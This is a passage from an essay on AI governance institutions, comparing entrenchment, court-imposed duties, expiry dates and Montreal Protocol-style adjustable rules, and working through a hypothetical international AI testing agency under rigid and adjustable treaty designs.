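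Entrenchment is legal protection that makes an institution harder to weaken than an ordinary law would. A clause in the German constitution, for example, can change only with two-thirds majorities in both chambers. The European Central Bank has even stronger protection, because its independence rests on EU treaties that can be amended only if every member state agrees. This helps a bank that manages a currency, since people need to trust its promises for decades. But if an AI body's rules were equally rigid, it might be impossible to update them. Entrenchment also fails against a large enough majority. Hungary's commissioner lost this protection when a new government rewrote the constitution.

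Courts can protect a duty even when no special institution exists. One example is the German ruling of March 2021 that the national climate law endangered people's later freedom. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021) sets out the reasoning:

1. The constitution obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, which requires it to stop adding to global warming.
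2. A limit on warming implies a limited amount of carbon dioxide that the country may still emit.
3. The law allowed Germany to use up much of this amount by 2030.
4. Nearly everything people do still causes emissions, so the state would then have to restrict their freedom severely.
5. Today's law therefore already threatened the later freedom of the people who had complained, some of whom were very young.

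The judges objected to how the law planned for the years after 2030, though they did not find the 2030 target itself too weak. The law required the government to set later limits only once, in 2025, and didn't say how far ahead these should reach. The court gave parliament until the end of 2022 to write better rules and said these should at least set how often new plans were due.

This route worked because the successful complainants were alive. The court rejected the complaints of two environmental associations that had sued as "advocates of nature", and a group claiming to represent people born in 2090 might well have failed too. A similar AI case would therefore need a young person who could show that a decision now would restrict her freedom later. That seems possible for permanent surveillance, but much harder for a harm that would begin after her death.

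Some of the reasoning would carry over to AI. The judges held that when the science is uncertain, legislators must consider even indications of serious or irreversible environmental damage, if these are reliable enough. They also held that Germany could not excuse itself by pointing to other countries' emissions. AI developers and their governments often make the same excuse about rivals. But the constitutional clause concerns the natural environment. AI also has no equivalent of a remaining carbon budget that experts can estimate and divide between generations, so a judge would find it much harder to say when parliament had allowed too much risk.

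Later events in Germany show how far such a duty reaches. Parliament tightened its climate targets in 2021 but changed the law again in 2024. Baumann Rechtsanwälte (2026), a law firm representing people who are challenging the 2024 change, argues that the change abolished binding targets for individual sectors and significantly weakened the procedure for correcting missed targets. Their case was still open in May 2026. The Constitutional Court had asked outside specialists to comment on four such complaints, and they replied in *Stellungnahme des Expertenrats für Klimafragen zu den Verfassungsbeschwerden* (2025). Judges in an AI case would also need help from outside specialists.

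Germany's highest administrative court has strengthened the duty by ruling that the national climate targets are binding and that environmental associations can sue to have the government's climate programme extended (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, *Klage auf Ergänzung des Klimaschutzprogramms 2023*, 2026). Yet a 2026 country report published by Avosetta, a group of environmental lawyers, cites an assessment that the governing coalition's policies will not meet those targets. Courts can't write and carry out a government's policies, even though they can stop it from forgetting its duty.

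### A lasting institution can be wrong

An institution designed only to survive may do the wrong thing for a century, for example by following a mandate written for a danger that has passed. Staff rarely volunteer to close their own office, and some of the theories Eilstrup-Sangiovanni reviews predict that they will look for new tasks instead.

Institutions sometimes do well by changing their purpose. West African governments founded the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) in 1975 to integrate their economies, but it achieved little in trade. In 1990 it turned to security, and Gray reports that many observers now consider its peacekeeping system the most effective in Africa. An AI body might likewise find a more useful task than its founders imagined. But it could also drift from preventing irreversible harm towards handling consumer complaints, because voters would thank it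 more for that. A narrow mandate prevents this drift, but it also prevents useful changes of direction.

An institution can also be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the industry it regulates, or the government of the day, rather than the public. Money, the prospect of jobs and a lack of expertise can all cause this. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX airliner. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and a congressional inquiry concluded that the agency had delegated too much. The agency had existed for sixty years and was in no danger of closing. An AI regulator whose staff couldn't run their own tests would depend on developers in the same way.

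Capture by a government could be worse. An office that can inspect every large data centre and demand access to every powerful model would help rulers who wanted to keep power for good. They could use it to find rivals' systems and stop anyone else from building one. A body meant to prevent AI-driven lock-in would then help cause it, and strong entrenchment would make it harder for later citizens to remove the office.

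Sharing control is the usual protection. Different institutions can appoint different members of the board, a court can review orders to stop a project, and an outside auditor can publish what the inspectors have done. Each of these measures slows the body down. They are also weak against a government that controls all the institutions involved, which is another reason to place some of the power in a different country.

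### Expiry dates, reviews and adjustable rules

The simplest way to keep a bad institution from lasting is to give it an expiry date, so that it ends unless somebody acts to continue it. The European Coal and Steel Community ended this way in 2002, when its fifty-year treaty expired and the rest of the European Union carried on its work. But only 4 of the 218 defunct organisations in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's study ended because a treaty expired.

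An expiry date removes good institutions too. Suppose an AI body must win a renewal vote every ten years and has a 90 per cent chance each time. Its chance of passing five votes is 59 per cent. If it also faces a 2 per cent yearly risk of ending from other causes, the votes reduce its chance of lasting fifty years from 36 to about 21 per cent. Opponents could let it lapse without arguing against it, as Israel's parliament did with its commission for future generations.

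Supporters of expiry dates often want them to close down public bodies. The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours smaller government, argues for a commission that would regularly examine whether agencies and programmes are needed, so that Congress could end more of them. There is a fair case for treating farm subsidies this way. For an institution that guards against permanent harm, it is safer to require a review but let the body continue unless legislators vote to close it. The reviewers should have to publish their findings, and the government should have to answer within a fixed time, because reviews can otherwise go unread.

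Courts can also impose a duty to revise. The German parliament's research service, Wissenschaftliche Dienste (2026), lists a duty to correct existing law among the limits that the climate ruling places on legislators.

Treaties are harder to revise than national laws, because governments normally have to ratify each change. The Montreal Protocol, which governments agreed in 1987 to protect the ozone layer, avoids much of this problem by separating two kinds of change:

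- **Adjustment:** members can alter the limits on a chemical that the treaty already covers. They try to reach consensus, but a two-thirds majority can decide if it includes most of the developing countries and most of the others. The new limit normally binds every member six months after formal notice, including those that voted against it.
- **Amendment:** adding a new group of chemicals requires ratification, and the change binds only the countries that ratify it.

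Under the Montreal Protocol, expert panels must assess the science, environmental effects, technology and economics at least every four years, which gives members a regular reason to reconsider the limits. The original treaty required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs, the best-known ozone-destroying chemicals, by the end of the century. In 1990 members agreed to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. Each time, they could build on a treaty that countries had already joined instead of persuading everyone to sign a stronger one.

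Amendments took longer. Members agreed in October 2016 to cover HFCs, which had replaced CFCs and turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. That change entered into force in January 2019, more than two years later, although it needed only twenty ratifications.

AI is harder to regulate than CFCs. A few companies made most of the CFCs, substitutes became available, and officials could count the tonnes produced. Nobody can measure dangerous AI capability so exactly, and a four-year gap between assessments would cover several generations of models. But the Montreal Protocol's distinction between adjustments and amendments would still help, because the threshold for testing models will go out of date quickly, while the duty to prevent irreversible harm should not.

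### One AI body under two designs

Imagine that thirty countries, including those with the leading developers, create an agency to test powerful AI models before release. It can delay a release for up to 90 days and must consider people not yet born. The founders could write its treaty in either of these ways:

| | Rigid design | Adjustable design |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, existence and funding | Only a change that all thirty ratify | The same |
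| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, fixed in the treaty | The same number at first, but 20 of the 30 members can change it |
| Time before a new limit applies | Until the last member ratifies it | Six months |
| Scientific review | None required | Every year, and after any surprise |
| Urgent cases | No special power | The director can order tests on a model below the limit |

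Five years later, a developer discovers a training method that needs a tenth of the usual computing power. Its next model uses 5 × 10²⁵ calculations, half the limit, but can do most of the work of designing a more capable successor. The rigid treaty gives the agency no right to test it. Even if all the members agree that the limit is now wrong, thirty parliaments have to ratify a new one. If ratification takes as long as it did for the HFC amendment, the developer could release several more models before the limit changes.

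Under the adjustable treaty, the scientists report within a month, and the members vote a month after that to lower the limit to 10²⁵. With six months' notice, the new limit applies eight months after the discovery. That is still slow for AI, so the director's urgent power matters more at first. She orders tests on the new model and holds up its release for 90 days. She could be wrong, and people who would have used the model well would lose three months. The treaty could limit that loss by letting a majority of members vote to end her order early.

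Then a new government takes office in the country with the largest developers, and it thinks the agency is badly damaging the industry. The rigid design now looks better, because the government can't raise the limit without the consent of the other 29 members. Under the adjustable design it needs only 19 allies, and it can offer them trade deals or cheap access to AI. It can also block any further tightening with 10 allies, because that leaves only 19 members and tightening requires 20.

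The founders could make the rules harder to loosen than to tighten. For example, raising the limit might take 24 votes, a published scientific report and a year's delay. A limit set during a false alarm would then stay too strict for longer. That is reasonable if loosening the rules could do permanent harm and strictness would at worst delay a product, but less so if the delayed models would have cured diseases.

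Neither design can stop the government from withholding its contribution or leaving. A reserve fund worth two years of spending would help cover a withheld contribution, and the institution may survive a withdrawal. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* reports that an organisation is more likely to die as a larger share of its members leave, but that the departure of a region's dominant power is associated with survival. Many such powers later return, often after reforms. The adjustable agency could offer reforms more easily, for instance by shortening tests for models that resemble ones it has already passed.

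Until the country returned, though, the agency would lack access to the companies that matter most, and it might become one of Gray's zombies. That would still be better than closing. Gray (2026) argues in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* that a stagnant organisation that keeps meeting can preserve its legal authority, institutional memory and working links between governments, and adapt when politics changes. The agency would have to keep its testers in practice, perhaps on models from the remaining members, because their skills would otherwise be out of date within a year or two.

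The other members would also have some leverage. The Montreal Protocol restricts trade in the chemicals it covers with countries that haven't joined, which gave producers a reason to want their governments to join. The remaining 29 countries could similarly refuse to let companies sell untested models in their markets. That would pressure a developer that needed foreign customers, but not a government that wanted the model for its own use.
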